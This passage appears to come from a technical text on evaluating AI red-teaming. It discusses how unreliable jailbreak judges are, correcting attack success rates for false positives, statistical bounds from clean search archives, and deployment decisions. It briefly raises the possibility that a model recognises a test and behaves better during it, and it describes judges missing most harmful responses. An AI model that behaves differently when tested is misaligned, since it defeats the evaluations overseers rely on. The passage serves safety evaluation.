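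*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how well judges do on such cases. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and the study compared four other judges with these labels. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They may still be useful on ordinary responses, most of which are clear refusals that didn't need labelling. But an archive consists of flagged responses, so a tester should probably expect results closer to the near-chance figure.

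One attack in the study makes as many as 10,000 attempts and keeps the response that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. In one comparison, this attack seemed the most successful, but after correction for false positives it had the lowest success rate.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that all the others got wrong.

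A tester can correct for false positives by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a dedicated classifier had a precision of 0.835 on 596 responses labelled by people. At that precision, about 84 of 100 flagged elites would be harmful.

A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common harmful responses are. Suppose a judge flags 95% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all responses are harmful, 95% of its flags are correct, but if 1% are harmful, only about 16% of its flags are. Precision therefore falls as the target model becomes safer, and using a figure measured on an older model will make the new one look worse than it is. If the archive is small enough, having people label the elites is more reliable.

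Judges also miss failures. In the same study, three general-purpose language models tested as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. With such a judge, a search could visit a cell hundreds of times, trigger several failures and still record the cell as harmless. People therefore also need to read a sample of responses from the apparently safe cells.

### Using an archive in a decision to deploy

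An archive is most useful for a release decision when it contains a failure that recurred on re-testing and that a human reviewer confirmed. Such a failure proves that the system can fail in this way, however many safe responses the archive also contains. The developer still has to decide whether the failure is serious enough to delay the release, but can discuss that using a concrete scenario.

An archive without failures is much harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what a clean result is worth. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the true harm rate p is below the value that solves

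(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

with 95% confidence. For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%. One might hope that 32,000 clean candidates from a search would give a far lower limit, but those candidates aren't independent, because each one depends on what the search found earlier. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

On that basis, three clean searches show only that another search of the same kind would find a failure with probability below 63%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 clean searches. This method is harsh, but it is hard to see a better one if the tester knows nothing else about the search.

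The tester can do better by finding out how the search performs on other systems. Let q₁ be the probability that it finds a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it finds one in an acceptable system. A clean search multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a system is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and a search reports a failure with probability q₁ if it is unsafe and q₀ if it is acceptable. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean search lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If q₀ is 0.85, the probability falls only to 40%, because the search reports failures in nearly every system and a clean result is mostly luck. Kaur concludes that a high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative, because that depends on how well the test separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones.

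To estimate q₁, the tester needs a system known to be unsafe, and the version from before the repair is an obvious candidate. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires an acceptable system, which may not exist yet. A model that recognises the test and behaves better during it would make the estimate of q₁ too high.

The same search can compare two versions of a system if it is run from scratch on each. Reusing old attacks makes the new version look safer than it is. In Rainbow Teaming, a model resisted nearly all the held-out prompts, but 39% of the prompts from a fresh search still succeeded against it.

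A filled archive does not measure how often users will encounter a failure, because the search picks the worst scenario it finds in each cell and the archive gives every cell the same weight, however rare that kind of scenario is in practice. Even ordinary test sets have this problem. Kaur found that the prompts in two public sets of harmful requests were about three times as similar to one another as to a sample of real user queries. That sample reflects ordinary use, however, and real attacks may look more like the test sets.

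A developer who knows how often each kind of scenario occurs can weight the cells by those frequencies when bounding average severity. In the earlier example, 10% of the cells were unrepaired and the average was at most 0.145. If that 10% accounts for half of all use, the bound becomes 0.5 · 0.05 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.525. An attacker who knows where the unrepaired cells are would use only those, making the average 1.

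The developer needs a random sample of ordinary use to estimate its harm rate, and rarer harms require larger samples. By Kaur's figures, keeping the chance of missing a harm below 5% takes 299 independent prompts if the harm occurs once in 100 uses, and 29,956 if it occurs once in 10,000. For very serious harms that are rarer still, a large enough sample is impractical. The developer then needs a limit that holds whatever the model does, such as the $1,000 account, and can use the archive to help decide where to put it.
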